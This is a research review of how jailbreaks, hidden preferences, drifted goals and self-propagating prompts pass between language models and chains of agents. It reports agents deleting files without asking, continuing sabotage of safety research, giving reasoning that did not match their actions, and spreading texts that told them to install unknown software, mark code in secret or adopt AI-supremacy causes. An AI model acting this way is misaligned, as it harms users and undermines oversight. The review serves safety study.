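A jailbreak is a text that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. Jailbreaks are useful evidence here because researchers have tried many of them on many models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised strings of characters on open models and found that the strings also worked on some commercial models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a success rate of around 24% for strings optimised on the open model Vicuna and tried on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figure is weak evidence of how vulnerable current ones are.

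Success rates also vary widely between targets, which an average hides. Gupta and colleagues optimised strings against two models that accept both images and text, then tried them on 14 others. A single string's success rate could range from 0 to 100% depending on the target. There was some sign that strings transferred better to targets built on the same language model as a model they were optimised against.

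Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to explain such differences. They gave 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families the same 10,329 prompts, which applied 33 known techniques to 313 harmful requests. A judge model scored ten responses per prompt from each model. The team then compared the models' representations, the internal vectors that a model computes for a text, using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose vectors lay nearest to it in each model. If *G* and *H* are the sets of neighbouring pairs in two models, their similarity is

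|*G* ∩ *H*|/|*G* ∪ *H*|,

or the number of pairs they share divided by the number of pairs that appear in either.

The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one tended to predict its success on the other. Highly similar models never showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar models showed strong transfer. This correlation could have come from something else the models share, such as their safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. Training Qwen-2.5 14B to imitate Gemma-2 27B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42.

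After one model was trained to imitate another, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator became more likely to work on the original. The original had not changed, so the imitator must have become better at predicting how the original responds. This makes shared representations a plausible cause of transfer. If the same holds for ordinary instructions, a pipeline of models with similar representations should be more predictable than a pipeline of models that only get similar scores.

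Transfer also depends on the kind of text. A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that prompts asking a model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. The researchers suggest that ordinary language uses representations that the models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. A simpler explanation is that some models can't decode the cipher.

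A model can understand a text without acting on it, so a refusal is poor evidence that the model misread it. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, benign self-propagating goals spread in all the models they compared, while harmful ones spread only in some. Safety training shouldn't block an ordinary goal like the archive's, so jailbreak rates probably understate how well it would transfer.

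### Text and internal vectors

Gupta and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect text to transfer better than a signal tuned to one model's internals. Imagine two models that always produce the same output but arrange their internal vectors differently. The first turns a text *x* into a vector φ(*x*) and outputs *w*·φ(*x*), where *w* is a fixed list of weights. The second uses the vector *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. Its output is

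(*Q*ᵀ*w*)·(*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w*·φ(*x*),

so any change to the text has the same effect on both.

Suppose instead that someone adds the same vector δ directly to each model's internal vector. The first model's output changes by *w*·δ, but the second's changes by *w*·(*Q*δ). If *Q* is a random rotation and δ is the vector of its length that most affects the first model, the ratio of the second change to the first is the cosine of a random angle. In *H* dimensions, the average size of this cosine is about √(2/(π*H*)). With 4,096 dimensions, the second model's output would change by about 1.2% as much as the first's on average, and the change would be as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one.

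Real models don't compute the same function or differ by a random rotation, so the calculation only shows what could go wrong. Gupta and colleagues tested the idea with soft prompts, lists of vectors fed into a model in place of words. Soft prompts optimised to jailbreak one language model were overwhelmingly ineffective on others. They could transfer only between models with closely aligned representations.

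Attacks can transfer more easily between models with a common origin, but further training can stop them from working. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes four models that started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data. An image optimised against one of them raised the score for harmful but helpful answers from about 15% to between 40 and 60% on the other three, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was optimised against. In another test, images optimised against an early version of a model stopped working on later versions.

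### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is a striking case of a signal that depends on a shared origin. Cloud and colleagues, who published the finding in *Nature* in 2026, showed that one model can pass a trait to another through training data that appears to have nothing to do with it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out the procedure:

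1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher produces unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removes anything that refers to owls.
4. The researchers train a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on what remains.

The student may then name the owl as its favourite animal more often than a control model trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) divides the process into two stages. First, the trait leaves statistical traces in the teacher's output. Then the student acquires the trait by training on that output. Sometimes a related trait also becomes more likely in the student.

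Traits generally fail to pass from teacher to student when the two come from different base models. In the original experiments, students trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher picked up its traits if they were also based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not if they were based on Qwen2.5. One explanation is that two copies of a model share an internal arrangement, so small adjustments that fit the teacher's numbers also move the student toward the teacher's preferences. In a different model, fitting the same numbers could shift preferences in any direction.

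Researchers still disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model and leaves most of the model unchanged. Either way, subliminal learning could affect a relayed goal only if a developer later trained a model on the messages.

### A hidden preference in a chain of agents

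Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, looked for a similar effect without any training. They first tried every three-digit number in a model's system prompt to find those that made it favour a particular animal. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 613, for example, made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

They then ran chains of six agents, all using the same model, with each agent passing a message to the next. Only the first agent had a system prompt about the number, and a user prompt told it to spread its love of the number. The team discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked each agent for its favourite animal.

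Talking about any number can change the answer. The first agent answered "lion" about 21 times as often after conversations about random numbers as it did without a conversation. The table therefore shows how many times as often the agents named the target animal after conversations about selected numbers as after conversations about random ones, averaged over ten numbers of each kind.

| Target animal | First agent | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
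|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Chimpanzee | 217.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Panda | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The hidden preference faded quickly, often losing most of its strength at the first handoff. By the sixth agent, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. Chains of Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar effect.

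The signal also had a much weaker effect than a plain instruction. In chains of three Qwen agents, the team compared numbers that had made the model more truthful with numbers that had made it less truthful. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed by an average of 1.0 point at the first agent and 0.4 at the third. A system prompt that openly told the model to behave badly lowered its accuracy from 78.7% to 63.4%.

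Weckbecker and colleagues say that the link between a number and an animal is specific to each model, so agents using another model might come to favour 613 without favouring lions. They did not test a chain of different models, but if they are right, a different model in the middle would not necessarily stop the preference for lions from spreading. It could pass on text favouring 613, which any model can read, and a Qwen agent further along could then start to favour lions. Testing the middle model alone would not reveal a preference for lions, because it would never have had one.

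### Does plain meaning cross model families better?

Most of this evidence favours plain meaning, but two results complicate that conclusion. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes prompts optimised on Vicuna to have the same effect as ordinary prompts. People generally can't understand these prompts, but they often work on other models too. When GPT-4 graded how faithfully the responses to 100 such prompts answered the original prompts, more than half received the top mark on every other model except Claude 3 Haiku.

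That result doesn't show that signals tied to one model's internals transfer well. The optimisation started from prompts suggested by GPT-4, so the final text may have kept fragments of their ordinary meaning. Even without those starting prompts, a string could look like nonsense to people and still contain associations that many models learned from similar data. People's ability to read a text therefore doesn't reliably show whether its effect is specific to one model.

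The other result is harder to reconcile with a simple preference for text. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B for 20 image datasets and moved them to Qwen3.5-9B. It also had Qwen3-VL-8B describe each soft prompt in words and gave Qwen3.5-9B the description instead. The soft prompts did better than the descriptions on 18 of the 20 datasets, by an average of 2.3 points.

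Here, putting the signal into words lost more of it than transferring it to the other model did. The two models come from the same developer, so their representations may be fairly well aligned, whereas a description loses some of the signal before it reaches any other model. Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts mostly stopped working with less closely related models. Plain language probably has its largest advantage between models with different training, and may have none between two versions of one model.

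A direct test would use three forms of one goal: a plain instruction, an optimised string and a soft prompt, all adjusted to work equally well on model A. Researchers would then try each form on a later version of A, a related model and a model from another developer. If plain meaning transfers better, the plain instruction's advantage should grow as the models become less similar to A. The test should also include cases that the instruction leaves open. All four models might ask a file's owner before deleting it, but then act differently when the owner doesn't reply.

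## Does a model adopt the drifted goal of the model before it?

A model can adopt the drifted goal of the model before it, even when it receives the original instruction word for word. When one agent takes over from another, the software often passes on the whole working record, including the earlier agent's reasoning and actions. Suppose the archive's new agent receives the full instruction, which prohibits deleting files without asking, followed by a log in which the old agent deleted forty files without asking. Every example the new agent has of how to do the job then contradicts the instruction.

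The new agent might delete files because it imitates the pattern in the log, because it infers that the owners lifted the rule in a conversation the log doesn't show, or because it never compares the log with the instruction.

The new model could wrongly conclude that the prohibition has been lifted if it treats each unrequested deletion as independent evidence. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the prohibition still applies, and considers each deletion 1.5 times as likely if somebody has lifted the prohibition. After 12 deletions, it would think the prohibition had more likely been lifted than not. The deletions aren't independent, though, because an agent that misreads a rule once will probably misread it every time, so forty deletions may be hardly more informative than one.

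### The trading simulation

Most of this evidence comes from a stock-trading simulation that Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Technical Report*. An agent manages a fund's portfolio, and its system prompt gives it a goal, such as maximising profits. Each quarter it usually receives a budget, growth forecasts for several stocks, and tools for checking emissions, buying and selling. The fast-growing stocks have high emissions, so the agent can't maximise profits and minimise emissions at once. It also receives emails and news articles that pressure it towards the other goal without ordering it to adopt that goal. If the agent shifts towards the other goal, later articles praise the change.

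The team tested four models, all now old, and scored drift against a baseline run without pressure. An agent that invested 80% of its budget in line with its goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. When the system prompt simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With emissions reduction as the goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every model.

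Agents did worse when they had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing the temporary goal for 16 quarters, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had a drift score above zero for its investment choices in 240 runs. Sonnet did score above zero when it continued from GPT-4o mini's record, and GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Sonnet's. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that drift can pass from one model to another through a record.

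### Fresh starts and takeovers

Menon and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini and seven newer model variants: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without "thinking", in which the model reasons at length before acting. The goal was to maximise profits. A strengthened system prompt told the agent to use its entire budget, including money tied up in stocks it could sell. The drift score for a given quarter was

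0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned)/total,

where "aligned" and "misaligned" are the amounts invested for and against the goal. If all the money is invested, this is simply the misaligned share. Arike and colleagues had measured investment over the whole run, but this score lets an agent return to zero by correcting its portfolio.

When the newer models started fresh, their drift stayed at zero through 30 quarters of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o-mini drifted with the same prompt, so the stronger prompt can't fully explain the newer models' stability.

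Next, the newer models took over for ten quarters from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted toward low-emission stocks during a 30-quarter run. The profit goal remained in the system prompt, and the pressure continued. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini now adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Claude and Gemini usually identified the profit goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed it consistently. Most models' results varied considerably across their ten runs. Every run started from the same GPT-4o-mini record, so a different record might have given different results.

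In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini first reduced emissions as a temporary goal, then kept doing so for ten quarters after it should have switched to profits. When the temporary phase lasted 16 quarters, only GPT-5.1 and the thinking Gemini consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters of taking over from it, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the phase lasted 32 quarters. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones.

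The score can't distinguish a model that adopts the earlier model's goal from one that only fails to sell the stocks it inherited. Suppose the budget is the same every quarter, prices don't change, and GPT-4o-mini put everything into low-emission stocks. A successor that invests all its new money correctly but sells nothing would score 26/36, or 0.72, after the shorter phase and 42/52, or 0.81, after the longer one. The second score is higher only because the successor inherited more stocks. This could explain part of the increase in drift that Menon and colleagues found with longer records. They count unsold stocks as drift, which is reasonable because the prompt told agents to use the whole budget. But at the archive, the same distinction would be between an agent that keeps deleting files and one that stops but doesn't restore what is missing.

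The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room. The system prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while reports of deaths and bad publicity pressured them to put the sickest first. The drift score was the number of ordering mistakes in the queue divided by the number possible. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from a GPT-4o-mini that had been under this pressure. When the record included a temporary goal, Qwen and the standard Gemini did not fully recover.

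The standard Gemini and the thinking Claude drifted in the emergency room even when they started fresh, yet both recovered after taking over under the same pressure. Each experiment had only five runs, so this may be noise. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task made recovery easier. The queue also partly cleared on its own as patients left to see a doctor, whereas a misaligned stock stayed in the portfolio until the agent sold it.

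### The case for imitation

Models pick up habits from a conversation record even when no goals conflict. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports that models that continued another model's conversation wrote more like that model, and that the effect was still present six turns later. Restating the earlier turns in a third party's words removed much of the shift. Rewriting them in a third model's style moved the continuation toward that model instead. This is good evidence that models imitate the style of earlier turns, but not that they adopt another model's goals.

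Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found that working habits can carry over too. On shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned verification more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but when it inherited the smaller model's record, it did so about as rarely as that model. Performance across the tasks also tended to fall after a switch from a weaker model to a stronger one, even when the inherited record contained the same successes and failures as the stronger model's own. A successor that also picks up a habit of not checking its work may be less likely to notice that the work contradicts the instruction.

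In the trading simulation, the successor inherited both a record and a portfolio, so either could have caused the drift. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, separated the two in coding tasks. A stronger model took over from a weaker one and always received the files the weaker model had edited. When it also received the full record, it recovered 47% of the quality gap between the two models in the Claude family and 36% in the GPT family. Without the record, it recovered 64% and 84%, so the record did harm beyond any problems in the files.

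Only the models without the full record were told that another agent had done the earlier work. This notice alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because models that received a summary were also told this, and in the GPT family they recovered only 40%. The experiment measured whether the code worked, and a model can write bad code while pursuing the right goal.

The direction of the switch matters too. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), models answered questions about a passage that stayed in view. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored about 0.04 lower when it took over from GPT-5-nano, while GPT-5-nano scored about 0.04 higher when it took over from Gemini 3. Switches within the GPT-5 family made almost no difference.

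Arike and colleagues tested imitation more directly by altering the record of the temporary phase. When they replaced the record with a single token repeated to the same length, agents drifted less in almost every case, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause of drift. They also kept the user messages but replaced the agent's actions with random strings, and agents drifted more as the number of strings grew.

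Random strings give a model no reason to believe that its goal has changed, so this result favours imitation over inference as the explanation. But an agent that copies the strings doesn't invest, and not investing is scored as drift. The test is therefore stronger evidence that a bad record can disrupt an agent than that it can give the agent a new goal. Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

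### Tests of the other explanations

Menon and colleagues ran two further tests that help separate the explanations. In the reversal test, a model pursued profits for 15 quarters before the researchers changed its system prompt to make emissions reduction the goal. A model that continued its own pattern would keep pursuing profits. In the contradiction test, the system prompt set the profit goal, and a user message immediately followed with an instruction to minimise emissions instead. This test included no misleading record or other pressure.

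| Model | Takes over GPT-4o-mini's drifted record | Its own goal is reversed | A user contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Follows the profit goal | Switches | Follows the system prompt in every run |
| GPT-5-mini | Follows the profit goal | Switches | Follows the system prompt in every run |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Keeps the old goal | Best after the two GPT models |
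| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Switches | Usually follows the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Knows the goal, pursues it poorly | Switches | Usually follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Knows the goal, pursues it poorly | Switches | Better than standard Claude, which usually follows the user |

Qwen's results fit imitation well. Qwen followed the existing pattern in both tests that included a record, though it was fairly good at obeying the system prompt without one. This shows that ranking the system prompt above user messages doesn't protect a model from a drifted record.

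Imitation alone doesn't explain why the standard Gemini adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift but readily abandoned its own pattern when the system prompt changed. Gemini's training may have given it a mild bias toward lower emissions, since it moved in that direction in all three tests. The bias can't be very strong, because Gemini resisted the pressure when it started fresh, but combined with a drifted record it may have been enough to cause drift.

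The same doubt applies to all the takeover experiments by Menon and colleagues. Drift always meant lower emissions or treating the sickest patients first, both of which an assistant might prefer anyway. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) lists value alignment among the likely causes of drift, along with adversarial pressure and accumulated context. The natural control would give the newer models an emissions goal and an inherited record of drift toward profits. The swap between Sonnet and GPT-4o mini tested that direction, but the models were older and the effects were small.

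Some apparent drift comes from reasonable uncertainty about the instruction. After taking over, GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal when the system prompt didn't explicitly say that the budget included existing investments, but followed it consistently when the prompt said so. This clarification made much less difference to the other models. The record also contained praise for the greener strategy, which might suggest that the fund's goal had changed. But Arike and colleagues included occasional messages from management, partly to show that management would issue new instructions if it wanted a change.

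The transcripts support different explanations for different models. In a reversal run, the standard Claude kept ranking stocks by growth without mentioning its new emissions goal, which it seems not to have noticed. The thinking version recognised that its holdings were the opposite of what it should own and decided to sell them all. In another experiment, Qwen stated the profit goal correctly and identified two stocks to sell, but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". It had noticed the conflict but treated selling as something that needed permission. These are selected examples, and a model's stated reasoning may not be what caused its action.

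Newer models can still continue a course of action that they would not start unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic models records in which an attempt to sabotage safety research had already begun. None of the models sabotaged research unprompted, but Claude Mythos Preview continued the attempt in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match its output, so asking such a model about its goal may not reveal what it will do.

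UK AISI also measured "prefill awareness", its term for a model's recognition that it did not produce the earlier actions. A model that mistakes another's actions for its own may have less reason to question them. Researchers could test this in the trading simulation by giving successors the same record and portfolio, but telling only half of them that another model had made the decisions. If the models that were told drifted less, imitation of the pattern alone would be a poor explanation for the drift. A third group could receive the portfolio without the record.

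Each of these experiments involves a single takeover with the instruction intact, so they don't show what happens over a long chain of rewrites. Some successors drifted even with the goal in the system prompt, though repeating it at the handover might help. If the full record passed through several models, each would add its own behavior to it. GPT-5.1 might add ten quarters of correct trading, and Qwen might then add ten quarters of drift. It is unknown whether the next model would follow the longest stretch of the record or the most recent. If the drifted agent instead wrote a new brief for its successor, the brief might leave out the bad examples, but the agent could write its new priority into the instruction itself.

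## Can a text that asks to be passed on keep its goal from host to host?

Suppose the sentence "Include this message in every handoff" were added to the end of the archive's instruction. A host that obeyed could send the instruction to several agents, and each of them could do the same. With many copies in circulation, the text can survive a host's failure to pass it on, which would end its spread in a chain with one reader per hop. But the copies will differ, and the versions that hosts pass on most readily will become the most common, even if they have lost the archive's prohibition and so no longer carry the original goal.

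### How many new carriers each carrier produces

A carrier is an agent that has adopted a self-propagating text and passes it on. In an invented example, each carrier reaches 4 agents. Half of the susceptible ones become carriers, and resistant ones never do. If 40% of agents are susceptible, each carrier produces an average of 4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 new carriers. Starting from one carrier, the expected number of new carriers in the tenth round is about 0.1, so the text dies out. If 60% are susceptible, each carrier produces an average of 1.2 new ones, and the expected number in the tenth round is about 6.

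The text can persist in the second case, but if it starts with one carrier and the contacts are independent, it has about a 60% chance of dying out, because the first few carriers may all fail to reach a host that accepts it.

In this example, the threshold for the text to persist is 50% susceptibility. If susceptibility depends on the host model, a change in which models people use could decide whether a text persists. Which agents meet also matters. Suppose only 40% are susceptible, but they mostly work with one another, so that three of a carrier's four contacts are susceptible. Each carrier then produces 1.5 new carriers on average, and the text can persist among the susceptible agents even though most agents reject it.

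Carriers can also recover. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue that the spread of unsafe behaviour depends on how quickly agents adopt it and how quickly it is corrected. In the example with 60% susceptibility, if a quarter of new carriers dropped the text before reaching anyone, the average would fall from 1.2 to 0.9. Wu and colleagues measured only how readily agents adopt another agent's unsafe course of action. Agents took prohibited actions in 0 to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95% of tasks when they inherited a record in which such an action was under way. The experiment stopped at one recipient, so it did not show that the behaviour keeps spreading.

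### Which version becomes common

Copying can make up for losses without making a typical copy more faithful. Suppose each carrier of the archive's full text produces 1.5 new carriers, but one in ten of the new carriers loses the prohibition. The number of carriers with the prohibition still grows by a factor of 1.35 per round and should reach about 20 in the tenth round. But if the shortened version spreads equally well, only 35% of the carriers in that round will have the prohibition, which is the same as its chance of surviving ten hops of a simple chain with a per-hop fidelity of 0.9.

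Now suppose hosts pass on the shortened version more often, so that each of its carriers produces 1.8 new ones. The share of carriers with the prohibition falls to 15% by the tenth round and keeps falling towards zero. Selection works against fidelity here because the less faithful text spreads better.

Selection can also protect a goal. If each carrier of the full text produces 1.8 new carriers and each carrier of the shortened text produces 1.5, the share of carriers whose text includes the prohibition eventually settles at 40%, as long as enough susceptible agents remain. A goal that helps its text spread can therefore last indefinitely, despite a steady rate of copying errors. A rule against deleting files seems unlikely to have this advantage, since it gives a host no particular reason to contact anyone.

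*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a lineage of self-reproducing models stops evolving if it copies itself perfectly, because selection then has no variation to act on. Exact copying would protect a text's goal, but it would also prevent a text that works on one model from adapting to another.

### Automatic copying and chosen repetition

Researchers have studied self-propagating prompts for several years. Lee and Tiwari (2024) described malicious prompts that replicate across connected agents like a computer virus. Some other early attacks relied on software to copy the text. Others used strings that made a model repeat them as soon as it read them, which left the agent unable to do anything else. The spread of such attacks is weak evidence about whether a model will choose to pass on a goal.

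Self-propagating texts can also arise without an attacker. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues let models talk only to themselves or to other models. Texts tended to emerge that made the receiving model respond with something similar, which makes them close to fixed points of the exchange. The team reports finding such texts across different types of language model. But a text can reproduce itself this way without containing a goal.

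Papadopoulos and colleagues studied the case closest to a relayed goal, in which a text spreads only if agents choose to adopt it and tell others. They used an automated search to find texts that spread, so the results show what can happen with selected texts, not what happens with ordinary ones.

### A coding team with one carrier

In the first setting, six agents shared a workspace. Five had a coding project to complete, and the sixth had a system prompt with a cause and instructions to win the others over to it. The sixth agent could only send direct messages. The benign causes were the welfare of whales and of AI systems. The harmful ones were the supremacy of AI over humans and the global dominance of one country, with separate texts for China, the United States and Germany.

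At the end of each run, the software warned the coding agents that it was about to erase their context and let them save what mattered to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored their memory files. Retelling a story about whales earned 1 point out of 3. An agent counted as having adopted the cause only with the full 3 points, which required, for example, new arguments or its own proposals to protect whales. The score therefore measures whether agents took up the cause and doesn't show whether the original wording or arguments survived.

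Each team ran on a single model. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash took up the AI supremacy text, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. The benign causes generally spread in all the models, although DeepSeek failed to record AI welfare in its memory. The researchers attributed this failure mainly to limited ability.

The team had developed the harmful texts on Gemini 3 Flash, so the other models may have resisted partly because the texts suited Gemini better. That doesn't explain Haiku's resistance, because attempts to develop harmful texts for Haiku also failed every time.

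A text that took hold could displace the team's assigned goal. In one run, Haiku agents planned software for interpreting whale sounds. In another, Gemini agents stopped their coding work to serve the "liberation" of AI. Seriously harmful actions were rare. Agents sent commands to the cloud server's administrative interface in only one of 20 trials with the AI supremacy text.

Which agents could message each other mattered as much as the content of the text. In the default network, the first carrier could message all five other agents. In the alternative, it could message only one, which could then message the rest. Adoption was much lower in this second network because the middle agent often failed to persuade the others. Much of the spread in the default network had therefore come directly from the first carrier, which still had the original text in its system prompt and could repeat its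 case throughout the run.

### Brief meetings with wiped context

The second setting removed that constant source. Two agents met, exchanged messages over ten turns each, and then lost their conversation. A carrier kept only its files. The software inserted one of these files, which the agent could edit, into the agent's system prompt at the start of the next session. New agents normally began with OpenClaw's default version of this file, which gives general advice about being helpful and careful.

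The team ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided them evenly among the newest carriers, because the number of meetings would soon have become unmanageable if every carrier had met several new agents. The share of new agents that became carriers estimates the transmission probability *p*. The text can spread if carriers meet more than 1/*p* agents on average.

The most detailed figures are for texts with instructions to take an action rather than to believe in a cause. The actions were creating a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly marking code files, deleting files from a user's home directory, and installing software from an unknown source. The table shows how meetings ended.

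| Carrier | New agent adopted the text | Carrier failed to pass it on | New agent failed to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, set up by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later carrier, text in its system prompt | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later carrier, text only in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

About 88% of later carriers had the text in their system prompt, so the overall transmission rate after the first hop was about 50%. At that rate, a carrier would need about two meetings on average to pass the text to one new host. A carrier with the text only in other files would need about six, mostly because such carriers tended to miss or dismiss the instruction to spread it.

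Transmission fell a little at the second hop, largely because agents merged the text with OpenClaw's default file, and then stayed roughly constant. By contrast, the hidden animal preferences that Weckbecker and colleagues passed through chains weakened with nearly every hop. The texts that lasted usually included instructions to copy them word for word, which hosts often followed.

All four actions, including deleting files, spread with both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. Haiku had rejected every openly harmful cause, but the successful texts presented these actions as useful, so a host's resistance probably depends on whether it recognises the harm. With the installation text, fewer Haiku agents carried out the action as specified, because some inspected the software before running it.

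A model's resistance also depended on the kind of text. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy but was about as susceptible as Haiku to the action texts. Sonnet 4.6 was completely resistant. Even the first agent refused the text in its own file and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when it started without OpenClaw's default file. Both models objected to self-replication regardless of what the text asked for.

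Agents with work to do spread the texts less, mostly because they did that work instead. Agents carrying a text often found files from an earlier coding task, resumed the task and never mentioned the text. Giving agents a distinct personality did not reduce the spread.

### When the text spreads and the goal fades

For the causes, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured spread and content separately over chains of ten hops. They counted an agent as a carrier if its files would probably lead it to pass something on, even if the cause had changed. They then asked each carrier questions designed to reveal the original cause and scored the answers from 0 to 2.

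Some texts kept their cause mostly intact for ten hops, while others lost it but spread just as well as before. A call to defend AI rights became a promise among agents to treat one another as real. A text about American dominance became a statement that agents depend on their computer hardware and operating system. A text about the superiority of machine intelligence became an instruction for agents to preserve a framework until humans gave them goals.

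The team gives two reasons for the drift. OpenClaw's default file mixed its advice about being helpful with the cause, and agents retold the text in their own words, often making it more acceptable to themselves. The drift resembles the attractors that Perez and colleagues found when models rewrote ordinary prose. Here the attractor may be a cause that a helpful assistant can comfortably hold, which would explain why machine supremacy turned into deference to humans.

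Texts developed for the coding team did worse when the researchers moved them to the chain. Those about AI supremacy and German dominance failed at the first meeting, and the whale text lasted only a few hops. The other three, about AI welfare, Chinese dominance and American dominance, reached the tenth hop, but the agents passing them on had hardly adopted the cause. These agents scored low on the questions about it, and the scores tended to fall as the chain went on.

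In the ten-hop chains, a text could still spread after losing the cause. To see whether changed texts could spread better, the team ran the four action texts for 20 hops, with 20 meetings per hop, and erased all files except the one in the system prompt. For each surviving text, they measured the share of its six-word sequences that also appeared in the original.

All four texts reached the twentieth hop. Changes to the texts about marking code and deleting files mostly disappeared, and most of the final versions were identical to the originals. The installation text settled into a form that kept only part of the original. Versions of the cryptocurrency text fell into two groups. One group stayed fairly close to the original but slowly drifted from it, and the other had almost nothing in common with the original.

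The researchers then tested the surviving versions in 50 new meetings each. Some versions of the installation and cryptocurrency texts spread better than the originals. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because a measured rate of 50% over 50 meetings has a standard error of about 7 points, and because the best of several versions will look better than it is. Still, this is direct evidence that retelling can produce variants that spread better.

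According to one surviving cryptocurrency text, readers could change the slogan, rewrite the rules for spreading it, or abandon the whole practice, as long as they did so deliberately. The original text's purpose was to advertise, but after twenty hops this descendant made the advertisement optional.

### When hosts keep the goal and lose the instruction to spread it

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found the opposite pattern in simulated workplaces and households where each person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants never communicated directly, but their users exchanged reports and other files. One file contained a self-propagating text with a goal, which could be as harmless as a preference for a brand of soft drink. An outside service put a fresh copy of the text into each file a carrier sent it, so errors in wording could not build up over several hops.

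Each simulation used one model, with a text developed for that model. A judge model checked whether an assistant's memory contained the goal, and whether it contained enough of the instruction to spread it further.

| Host model | Assistants with the goal | Assistants with the goal and a usable instruction to spread it | Chance that the spread continued for another hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 0.71 |
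| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 0.98 |

In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants kept the goal more often than the instruction to spread it, which they tended to reword. The meeting experiment found the reverse, probably because an agent there could move on to the next hop only if its files would lead it to pass something on. Every carrier at a late hop therefore had some instruction to spread the text, but not necessarily the original goal. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also counted the assistants at which the spread ended. A study that looks only at texts still in circulation will make the instruction to spread seem more durable than it is.

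In the DeepSeek results, too, copying made up for losses. More than a quarter of the assistants that had adopted the goal lacked a usable instruction to spread it, yet the spread had an estimated 98% chance of continuing at each hop. The spread continued if any of several carriers succeeded, so the 98% figure doesn't measure per-hop fidelity.

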